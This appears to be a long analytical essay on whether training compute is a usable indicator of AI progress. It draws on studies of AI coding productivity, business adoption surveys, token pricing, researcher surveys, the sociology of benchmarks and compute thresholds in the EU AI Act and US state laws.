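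In *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, Marcus says he was criticizing the idea that simply scaling language models would lead to general intelligence, a form of the sufficiency claim. The results of 2026 do not refute him, because besides enlarging their models, companies added reinforcement learning, tools and better harnesses. The results do not prove him right either, since nobody has tried to reach the same scores by scaling up the methods of 2022 alone. The title of his 2022 essay is harder to defend, because the systems that kept improving were still built on deep learning.

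Defenders of scaling have also changed what they mean by the term. Beren (2026) observes in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* that the AI industry has talked about scaling since GPT-3, but has used the word for parameters, compute, data, data quality, reinforcement learning and finally the length of a model's reasoning. If all of these count as scaling, almost any improvement will confirm that scaling works.

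The index began rising faster while the training compute of the leading models grew slowly, which is hard to reconcile with equating progress with training compute. According to Epoch AI's post on GPT-5, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year, which would come to more than fiftyfold over the same period, but those runs did not always produce the best models. Total compute, including experiments and use, was still growing fast, so the record is consistent with the view that compute in this broader sense was driving progress.

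### What companies keep secret

The leading companies no longer publish their models' training compute, and often don't publish the parameter or token counts needed to calculate it. This is the biggest obstacle to settling the matter, because outsiders have to estimate compute from spending, chips and speed. Their estimates can support coarse claims, such as Epoch AI's that GPT-4.5 very likely used more training compute than GPT-5, but are much less useful for working out how much of a gain came from compute.

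Users can't tell from a released model how much of its lead over another model comes from training compute. If Astra used ten times as much training compute as GPT-5, its lead could come mostly from scale. If it used the same amount, most of the lead would have to come from better methods, better data or more inference compute.

Secrecy about training compute also makes it hard to learn from forecasts. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, because the easy gains from post-training would run out. GPT-6 Astra came out a year later, but OpenAI has not published its training compute, so nobody outside the company can say for certain whether the prediction was right.

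## Observations of AI in use

Outsiders may not know how much compute went into a model, but they can observe how people use it. Some critics think progress should be judged by use anyway. They hold that a technology advances when people can do more with it, so a model that beats every earlier benchmark score but changes nobody's work is not much of an advance. This is a stronger claim than saying that progress depends on people's purposes, because a tool could suit those purposes perfectly and still go unused.

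Who determines AI progress depends on what it means to say that people "can" use a model. Suppose a company sells a model that reads X-rays well, but a hospital still keeps its X-rays on film. The hospital's doctors can use the model in the sense that it is for sale, and by that standard progress is mostly up to the AI company. But they have no digital X-rays to give it, so if "can" means being able to use the model in practice, progress is partly up to the hospital.

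### Horses, railways and electric motors

The historian David Edgerton argued in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that histories of technology pay too much attention to inventions and too little to the things people used. The German army of the Second World War is famous for tanks and rockets, but it moved much of its equipment with horses, and had more horses than in the First World War.

Edgerton also warned that wide use does not prove importance. To judge what a technology contributed, people have to compare it with what they would have used instead. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated that without railways, American national income in 1890 would have been only a few per cent lower, because boats and wagons could have carried most of the freight. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) used a program trained to recognise AI-written code and estimated that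 AI writes 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States. Programmers would have written many of those functions themselves, so the figure does not by itself show how much AI contributed.

Paul David, another economic historian, explained why use can lag far behind invention in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. At first owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, and this made little difference. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines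 in the order of the work, build lighter factories on one floor, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this often required a new building, and it seldom paid to abandon an old one that still worked. David linked about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of these motors.

Someone measuring electricity's progress by generating capacity would have seen decades of rapid growth before factories became much more productive. The electric motor, David's case, did eventually raise productivity, but other technologies with disappointing early results may not.

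### Methods, products and adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) apply this kind of history to AI. They distinguish methods, such as language models, from the products companies build with them and the adoption of those products, and argue that each advances at its own speed. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan gives the language model as an example of a method and the AI code editor as an example of a product. In his example, early adoption is individuals using the editor to make simple apps. People then adapt to the technology, perhaps until everyone has personalized software. Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption in fields with serious consequences can lag decades behind methods because institutions and regulations change slowly. They also think people can learn about methods from benchmark scores, but very little about whether a product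 is useful.

In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had tried six models on tasks from its staff's real work, and that none, including the two at the top of its own capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

Training compute belongs to the first of these stages, while inference compute matters at the later ones.

### Twice as many code changes

Software is the field where researchers can follow use most closely, because programmers' tools record almost everything they do. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year with the help of AI. Output meant the number of merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that colleagues have reviewed and accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests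 at the company between January 2024 and April 2026.

The average active developer at the company went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other changes at the company may have contributed to that rise, so the study compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues in the same months. Its preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent. Two stricter methods, which compare new users only with developers who had not started yet, gave average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent. Neither gain was statistically significant, though these methods probably understate a gain that grows over time. By the end of the period, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. Edgerton's warning applies here, because AI contributed to nearly all pull requests but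 raised output by much less than that share suggests.

Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, but most of the gain came later, as they used it more. Practice might explain the later rise, but so might better models, since Anthropic released three during the study. The researchers tried to separate the two effects and could not. When they tested a made-up release date, in a month with no new model, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

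The gain also varied with the code the developers were working on. Output rose by 44 per cent in codebases started since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, a rise that could be due to chance. The newer code also used more modern technology, so its age may not be the reason. Still, the company had the same AI tools for both, much as the owners of old and new factories could buy the same motors.

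The value of the extra code is less clear. The pull requests got larger, and developers did not have to undo them more often. But the share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The company also paid for unlimited AI use, so He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

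Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, one of the company's two main AI tools, rose from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Some of that spending replaced spending on the other tool, which the company dropped. Even so, measuring progress by AI spending would have shown a far larger gain than measuring it by the developers' output.

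### From code to software that people use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today use it privately. The table shows output after developers had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

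| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

From the same study, a researcher could report that AI had raised output by 1,630, 180 or 30 per cent, depending on the measure of output. Of these measures, releases are the closest to something a customer can use.

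Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by weak links. People still have to review code, fit it together and decide when it is ready, so they limit how much extra code turns into finished software. The researchers estimate how easily AI's output can replace human effort at each stage, and get an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means not at all easily. A simple version of such a formula, giving the two inputs equal weight for the sake of illustration, is:

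Y = (½ · X^(−3) + ½ · H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Y is finished output, X is the work that AI produces and H is human effort, all starting at 1. The exponent of −3 follows from the 0.25. With H unchanged, doubling X raises Y by 21 per cent. A tenfold increase in X raises Y by just under 26 per cent, and no increase in X can raise it by more than 26 per cent. At that point, more compute for writing code would add almost nothing, but more reviewers would help a great deal. The limit changes if AI takes over some of the human work, as it did with code review at the company He and colleagues studied.

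Releasing more software may not lead to more use. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new programs in four large app marketplaces has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new programs in their first three months has not. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, where AI might be helping more.

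### Surveys of firms

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people at companies around the world. Among those at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 per cent said their company was scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22 per cent. Eighty per cent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37 per cent said it had increased their company's earnings before interest and tax, about the same share as the year before.

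The share of companies that benefited would have stayed at 37 per cent even if each had doubled its benefit, so the effect on earnings may have grown. But the share that credited AI with a significant effect and at least 5 per cent of earnings was also unchanged, at about 6 per cent. The 80 per cent is not very reliable, because people are bad at judging this. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with the AI tools of the time but believed afterwards that the tools had made them faster.

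*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported no effect on productivity or employment at their own firm over the previous three years. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but average use was only an hour and a half a week.

The US Census Bureau runs the largest regular count of AI use, sending a questionnaire to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, plots the results by firm size. In late 2023, between 3 and 5 per cent of firms, depending on size, said they used AI to produce goods or services. By September 2025, between 7 and 13 per cent did. That month the investment firm Apollo published a chart from these data that appeared to show adoption falling at large companies.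 In November the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, so the old and new series cannot be joined. In the new series, adoption at large companies has risen steadily. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts adoption among businesses of all sizes at 17.3 per cent in November 2025 and 24.6 per cent in early autumn 2026, though the question's wording changed again in between.

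Other counts are much higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share of businesses that pay for AI above half. That figure probably comes from the records of a payment company whose customers may not be typical. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of people who had completed a Goldman Sachs training programme for small businesses.

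| Group | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses (Census Bureau) | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| US firms with at least 250 staff (Census Bureau) | The same | 40.7% |
| US businesses in payment records | Paying for an AI product | Over 50% |
| Firms in four countries | Active use | 69% |
| Goldman Sachs programme alumni | Any use | 86% |
| Goldman Sachs programme alumni | Full integration into core operations | 15% |

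Adoption is rising on every measure that researchers have repeated, but estimates of it range from 15 to 86 per cent. A critic who wants to use adoption instead of compute to measure AI progress still has to choose among them.

### The price of a token and the price of a task

A falling price also lets people do more with a technology. Companies usually sell programmers access to a model by the token. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 posted prices to examine how fast tokens are getting cheaper and whether completed tasks are too.

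The price of a given model fell by only about 7 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Companies mostly kept the prices of existing models the same and released better models at similar prices. Zhu's hedonic price index, which holds ability constant, fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. Half of that fall came in two months, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

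The index depends on how far apart the models are in ability, as well as on their order. When Zhu left out six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but in one version of the calculation the yearly fall in the price of ability shrank from 53 to 30 per cent. Researchers who agree on the ranking could therefore still disagree widely about how fast the price is falling.

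The price of a task is the price of a token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses. If tokens get 50 per cent cheaper but a reasoning model uses five times as many, the task costs two and a half times as much. Zhu calculated three quality-adjusted price series for tasks, using different methods and starting months. The series starting in April 2025 rises by 36 per cent a year, the September 2025 series rises by 120 per cent, and the March 2026 series falls by 38 per cent. The margins of error are so wide that each series is consistent with no change. Zhu therefore withdrew a result about tasks from an earlier version of the paper and concluded that the data were insufficient to tell whether the price rose or fell. The main difficulty is that the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to all the earlier months.

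Researchers who track the lowest cost of reaching a fixed level of performance find much steeper falls. Zhu cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year, but noted that much of the progress on difficult benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. A fixed task can get cheaper while the hardest task that AI can do gets more expensive. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues that costs per task have risen because models now finish longer tasks. For tasks that a model completes half the time, Redwood estimates the cost at about 3 per cent of the cost of human labour.

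Even the supply of AI to users does not closely follow raw compute. Running agents depends on a chip's memory and its links to other chips as well as its speed. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

### Revenue, users and normal delays

People who think AI is advancing quickly can point to customers' increased spending on it. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, about thirteen times as much as a year earlier. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900. Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* (2026) notes that quarterly growth slowed from 144 to 47 per cent, but at 47 per cent a quarter, revenue would still more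 than quadruple in a year. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025.

These figures show that more than a few people want AI, but they are weaker evidence of how much people benefit from it. The software company's rising bill for Claude Code was revenue for Anthropic regardless of what the code was worth. Some of Anthropic's growth also probably came from rivals' customers. Firms will eventually stop paying for a tool that doesn't help them, but they might keep paying for a few years while they learn to use it or because they worry about falling behind.

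Anthropic's revenue also grew about three times as much as its spending on compute and infrastructure, which rose a little more than fourfold. Compute spending would have understated AI's growth at Anthropic and overstated it at the software company.

David's history shows that delays are also normal, so small effects on earnings do not mean that the technology has stalled. Firms' earnings could stay flat because models have stopped improving, or because they are improving faster than firms can reorganise. Model scores rose a great deal over the same period, which favours the second explanation. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, adds that a gradual start would not show that AI will keep resembling earlier technologies. For example, an AI system, unlike an electric motor, might do some of the reorganising itself.

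The argument that AI's benefits are delayed needs a time limit, or it could excuse any disappointing result. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, a forecast that can be checked in 2029. Such expectations have been too high before. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, about twice as many people expected AI to shrink their company's workforce as now report that it did.

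### Whether use measures AI or its users

If every AI company stopped releasing models tomorrow, firms would still have years of learning to do with the ones they had. Surveys would show rising adoption and perhaps rising productivity, which would be progress for the firms without any change in the models. Papert made a similar point about LOGO when he refused to treat a classroom's results as a fact about the programming language.

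How widely AI is used is a good measure of its effect on economic output, but it is a poor guide to what the newest model can do, and especially to how dangerous that model is. A model that could help one skilled criminal cause great harm would be dangerous even if 75 per cent of businesses had never tried it.

If progress means finished software or higher earnings, the field studies weaken the claim that compute is a usable indicator of it, because compute and those results can grow at very different rates. The studies provide little evidence about whether compute drives the models' abilities, since none compared models trained with different amounts of it. A large company could run a more informative experiment by randomly assigning half of its teams to keep last year's model while the rest got the new one. Improvement among the teams with the old model would show how much people had learned,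 and the gap between the two groups would show what the new model had added.

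## Surveys and social studies of AI researchers

Surveys suggest that few AI researchers believe more compute is all they need, so this belief probably doesn't explain why compute became the usual measure of AI progress.

### What researchers say about scaling

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and the analysis covered 327 active researchers, about 5 per cent of those who qualified. Only 17 per cent agreed that existing techniques, with all the compute and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve any important practical problem in the field. On average, respondents guessed that 47 per cent of their colleagues would agree, the largest gap between predicted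 and actual agreement on any question in the survey.

Michael and colleagues point out that young researchers may avoid a topic because they wrongly think their colleagues don't value it. The field could therefore keep measuring progress by compute even if most researchers privately doubt that compute is enough. But the average guess about colleagues' views was near 50 per cent, which is also what people would produce if they had no idea, and the guesses varied a lot.

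In the same survey, over 72 per cent said the field focused too much on scale, yet 57 per cent said recent large models were a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work). These answers are consistent, because someone can deny that scale is sufficient and still accept that it drives progress.

The most widely quoted survey is by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In its report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) found that 76 per cent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67 per cent worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

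The 76 per cent probably doesn't refer to all 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55 per cent chose reasoning and 31 per cent chose robots and other AI with a body. If the share for AGI was in that range, there were between about 110 and 200 doubters. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* applied the percentage to the whole sample, which would make 361 doubters. It also replaced "current AI approaches" with large language models, a narrower category.

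AAAI's wording left respondents to decide whether a language model with added reinforcement learning and tools still counted as a scaled-up current approach. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which calls the sufficiency of scaling "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting", raises a harder case. Some sceptics think present systems could neither become AGI nor invent the design that would. If a scaled-up system did invent that design, people could reasonably disagree about whether scaling had been enough.

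Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that most AAAI members thought human-level AI would need a heavy dose of symbolic AI, an older approach that works with explicit rules and logic. In AAAI's own figures, 61.8 per cent of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. But 79 per cent of those who answered these questions said reasoning was relevant to their own research, so many may have been judging methods they work on.

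Surveys are good evidence of what researchers believe, but those beliefs have been an unreliable guide to which methods would succeed. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts could choose several approaches that might contribute most to human-level AI. Cognitive science came first with 47.9 per cent, followed by neural networks with 39.6 per cent, faster hardware with 37.3 per cent and large datasets with 35.5 per cent. Most of the biggest advances of the next decade came from combining those last three, and cognitive science contributed much less. In the 2022 survey, half of the NLP researchers thought that explicit representations of grammar or meaning would be necessary for some important problem. Today's language models do very well without them, although the researchers would still be right if even one important problem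 required them.

### The "bigger-is-better" norm

If most researchers doubt that scale is enough, their beliefs can't fully explain the field's focus on it. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024) blames a self-reinforcing norm. Researchers earn prizes, jobs and funding by beating the best score on a few benchmarks, and large models tend to score best. Reviewers then ask for large experiments, which university laboratories often can't run without a company's help. Researchers who depend on a company for chips have less reason to ask whether the chips are necessary.

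Varoquaux and colleagues say they refute the assumptions that larger scale drives improvements in performance and that every interesting problem needs a large model. They plotted performance on six kinds of task against model size, memory use or training time, and found that performance tended to level off. The table shows how much memory is enough for a model to do well at five of these kinds of task.

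| Task | Memory needed |
|---|---|
| Finding objects in pictures | 0.7 GB |
| Outlining organs in medical scans | 1 GB |
| Representing the meaning of a text as numbers, for example for search | 1.3 GB |
| Labelling every part of a scene | Up to 3 GB |
| General language understanding | More than 20 GB |

At the usual two bytes per parameter, 0.7 GB holds about 350 million parameters, a five-hundredth as many as GPT-3 has. Varoquaux and colleagues also collected cases where simple methods were good enough. In one study of epilepsy patients, deep learning predicted seizures no better than logistic regression, a simple statistical method. A robot that could serve dishes used a vision network with only 11 million parameters and relied on training by people. The travel company Booking.com found that after a certain point, more accurate models stopped adding business value.

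These cases are good evidence against the second assumption but much weaker evidence against the first. Size is a poor measure of training compute, as Llama-3 8B and BLOOM showed, and a small model may have reached the flat part of the curve through long training. Scores with a maximum of 100 per cent must also level off eventually. Medical datasets are often small, which gives a large model little to learn from. People who say compute drives AI progress usually mean general-purpose models, and in the table general language understanding needs by far the most memory.

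Varoquaux and colleagues are more convincing about cost. In 2013 a games console could supply enough compute for an AI model in a day, but by 2020 the largest models needed more than a day on the world's biggest supercomputer. A single H100 chip can cost $40,000. They cite estimates that some AI start-ups pay cloud providers 80 to 90 per cent of the money from their early funding rounds, and that three large cloud companies supplied two thirds of the $27 billion AI start-ups raised in 2023. The cloud companies were partly funding their own customers, so they had a direct interest in AI that needs a lot of compute.

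### Values in the choice of test

Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, doubt that methods competed on neutral terms. They argue that when one type of model becomes popular, researchers start to test all models under conditions that suit it. Deep learning does best with plenty of data and compute, and as it spread, researchers paid more attention to results obtained with plenty of both.

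In an invented example, an older method recognises 80 per cent of pictures after training on 1,000 examples and 85 per cent after a million, while a neural network recognises 60 per cent and then 95 per cent. If researchers switch to tests with a million training examples because neural networks have become popular, the older method will look obsolete, although it is still better for anyone with only 1,000 pictures. Dotan and Milli conclude that the choice of test carries social and political values, because large tests favour organisations that can collect a lot of data and pay for a lot of chips.

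A choice that involves values can still be a good one. If most people who need image recognition can get a million pictures, the large test is more realistic. Dotan and Milli show that "deep learning won" is incomplete unless the conditions are stated, but researchers may still have chosen the right conditions.

"Efficient" can mean getting the same result with fewer chips, which helps a poor laboratory, or training a larger model on the same chips, which mostly helps a rich one. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) argues more generally that accuracy and efficiency look like purely technical values but become political when researchers decide how to define and prioritize them.

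In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson (2024) use interviews and a computational analysis of research papers to trace the field's narrowing further back. Until the late 1980s, they write, AI researchers mostly judged one another's work by peer review and theoretical argument. After funders lost patience, the American government pushed the field towards benchmarks, which test how well different systems predict the right answers for the same examples. Benchmarks showed newcomers what counted as success and funders what they were paying for. But researchers had less reason to explore ideas that would score badly at first, and the field gradually settled on ever larger deep-learning models. Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture", by analogy with growing a single crop.

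They accept that this system produced great achievements, and that its success challenges the belief that science needs free exploration to advance. Benchmarks favour compute when they record only accuracy, because a team then loses nothing by using a thousand times more chips than its rivals. A competition that limited each team's compute would reward a different kind of research.

### Who can afford to take part

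Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* that companies built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. Besiroglu and others (2024), cited by Varoquaux and colleagues, found that academic-only teams had become less common in compute-intensive research, especially on large general-purpose models. This correlation does not show that a shortage of chips drove academics out, since high salaries at companies may also have drawn them away.

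In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) tested what a university team could still do, and found that four graphics chips could train Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, in 18 days. Its developers had used 64 chips for three days, so the four-chip run took less than half the chip time, a better result than many academics would have expected. But training Pythia-1B on about 300 billion tokens takes only about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, using the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. The same four chips would need about 2,700 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, a scale the largest models have probably passed.

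Many academics study the open models that companies release, but they cannot test whether a neglected design would overtake the Transformer at the largest scale. The companies that could run such a test have already invested heavily in the Transformer.

### Whether scale simply worked

A simpler explanation for the field's interest in scale is that larger models kept getting better and people could roughly predict by how much. A manager who has to justify a $100 million training run will probably prefer a method with a scaling law to an untested idea. Varoquaux and colleagues concede part of this when they write that researchers turned to scale largely because large models had beaten small ones on benchmarks.

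The timing also supports it. AlexNet's developers wrote in 2012 that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". They were a university team with two graphics chips, and the survey from 2012 and 2013 suggests that most experts did not expect hardware to be a main contributor. A norm in favour of scale can hardly explain why they came to that view, though it could explain why so many others followed them and why few researchers have kept working on alternatives.

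A conference could test the two explanations by sending reviewers two versions of the same paper, one with small experiments and one with large ones, where the size doesn't affect the paper's claim. If scale is popular only because it works, reviewers should rate the two versions about equally. Consistently lower ratings for the version with small experiments would be evidence of a norm favoring scale.

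A funder could also give several neglected methods the same chips, engineers and years of tuning that Transformers have had. If some caught up, that would support the sociological account, and if none did, that would support the simpler explanation. The test would be expensive, and the funder would have to choose the methods before seeing any results. Otherwise each side could pick the examples that suited it, as people already do with the history of AI.

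Evidence is easier to get from companies that pay for their own compute and don't publish papers, and these companies have little reason to please reviewers. Varoquaux and colleagues cite a 2022 industry survey in which the most common models were simple linear models and decision trees. This suggests that large models were not the best choice for most business problems at the time. However, many companies have since started paying for large language models, which is hard to attribute to academic norms.

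### Sutskever and the interests on each side

Ilya Sutskever's change of emphasis carried unusual weight because he was one of AlexNet's three developers and later OpenAI's chief scientist. In an interview with Reuters in November 2024, he called the 2010s the age of scaling and said the field had returned to an age of discovery. At the NeurIPS conference the next month, he predicted that pre-training as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling. This contradicted the label he had given the 2010s a year earlier, so his labels are too loose to count as a careful history.

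Sutskever told Patel that companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest, which supports the simpler explanation. He also complained that scaling had led everybody to do the same thing, which is close to Koch and Peterson's complaint. He still expected the new age of research to use very large computers, but doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would by itself transform what AI can do.

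Sutskever also had a commercial interest. In 2024 he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which had raised about $3 billion by the time of the interview, far less than its largest rivals were spending. Its investors would benefit if good ideas mattered more than the biggest budget. But Sutskever had built much of his reputation on scaling, so he was partly revising his own earlier position.

Companies that have spent heavily on chips have the opposite interest. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'*, quotes the German AI researcher Kristian Kersting as saying of their investments that "they have to pay off". *Is AI progress slowing down?* recommends giving industry insiders' views less weight for this reason, and adds that insiders have a record of saying what suits them commercially. But commercial interest does not explain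 why Yann LeCun told AFP in early 2025 that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI, since he was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was spending billions of dollars on chips. He has since left to start a company with a different approach, so his interests now match his opinion.

Academics also have a stake in the debate, since those with only a few chips have good reason to hope that scale is not enough. In the 2022 survey, 82 per cent of academics said private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58 per cent of people in industry. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested to Barfield that career choice may explain some of the disagreement, since researchers who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies developing them. If so, the two groups would disagree about scaling even if nobody had changed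 their opinion to suit an employer.

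## Experience with compute thresholds in law

Since 2023, legislators in the United States and Europe have tied legal duties to the number of operations used to train a model. These laws are a practical test of the proxy claim, that compute is a usable indicator of AI progress. But legislators need compute to indicate only whether a model could cause serious harm on a large scale, which is narrower than progress.

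### The main thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected it from theft and the results of its safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. Under *Article 51*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. *Article 52* gives the provider two weeks to notify the European Commission. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument.

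The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using seven criteria in an annex to the Act. SpringLex's *Annex XIII* (2024), a reprint of the text, lists the first three as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute. Since compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, the third adds little to the first two. The others include the kinds of input and output a model handles, its measured abilities, and its number of users.

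California and New York use both compute and company size to decide which rules apply to a developer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also covered any model distilled from a larger one if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Later amendments made the law similar to California's, including its revenue test.

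| Rule | Compute threshold | Other test | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | None | Revoked |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Provider can rebut; Commission can designate other models | In force |
| California | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | In force |
| New York | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | From January 2027 |

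A revenue test spares small companies regardless of what models they train, so a start-up with little revenue could train a dangerous model and avoid California's heaviest duties.

### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker wrote her 2024 essay on compute thresholds when the American order was still in force and the EU had just adopted its Act. She first objects that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing. Larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more private information, but Hooker notes that these effects appear far below 10^25 FLOP. Better data and training methods also let small models do what only large ones could do before. Two models with the same training compute get the same legal treatment even if only one developer has trained its model to refuse dangerous requests.

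To justify a particular compute threshold, legislators would need to know which dangerous abilities appear at which amount of compute. Hooker argues that nobody can predict this well. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Skill at writing code has followed a fairly regular curve over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but many other abilities have not. She found that none of the policies justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another figure.

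Hooker also objects that a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. Doctors can use a fixed birth weight to decide which babies need extra care because the distribution of birth weights hardly changes from decade to decade. The distribution of training compute, however, is very uneven and changes every year. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded the American threshold for biological models by a factor of about six, yet Hooker saw no sign that it was much riskier than earlier models.

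Finally, training FLOP leaves out much of what developers add after training. A model can produce several answers and keep the best, look up current information, or read a whole book supplied with the question. Hooker cites estimates that some of these techniques improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. She also points out that the American order's lower threshold covered models trained "primarily" on biological data, so a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total. She adds that it was unclear how to count a system made of several models, each below the threshold.

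Hooker recommends examining the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models, ranked by an index of several measures that could include compute. The EU similarly sets its poverty-risk line at 60 per cent of the median income, so the line rises with the median.

A moving threshold would stay up to date, but it would select the same share of models each year, whether none of them or half of them were dangerous. A developer also couldn't be sure before training whether its model would be in the top 5 per cent, because that depends on what its rivals release.

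### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend thresholds while accepting much of this criticism. They say compute correlates with loss, loss with abilities, and abilities with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They still think it is the best available way to decide which models regulators should look at first.

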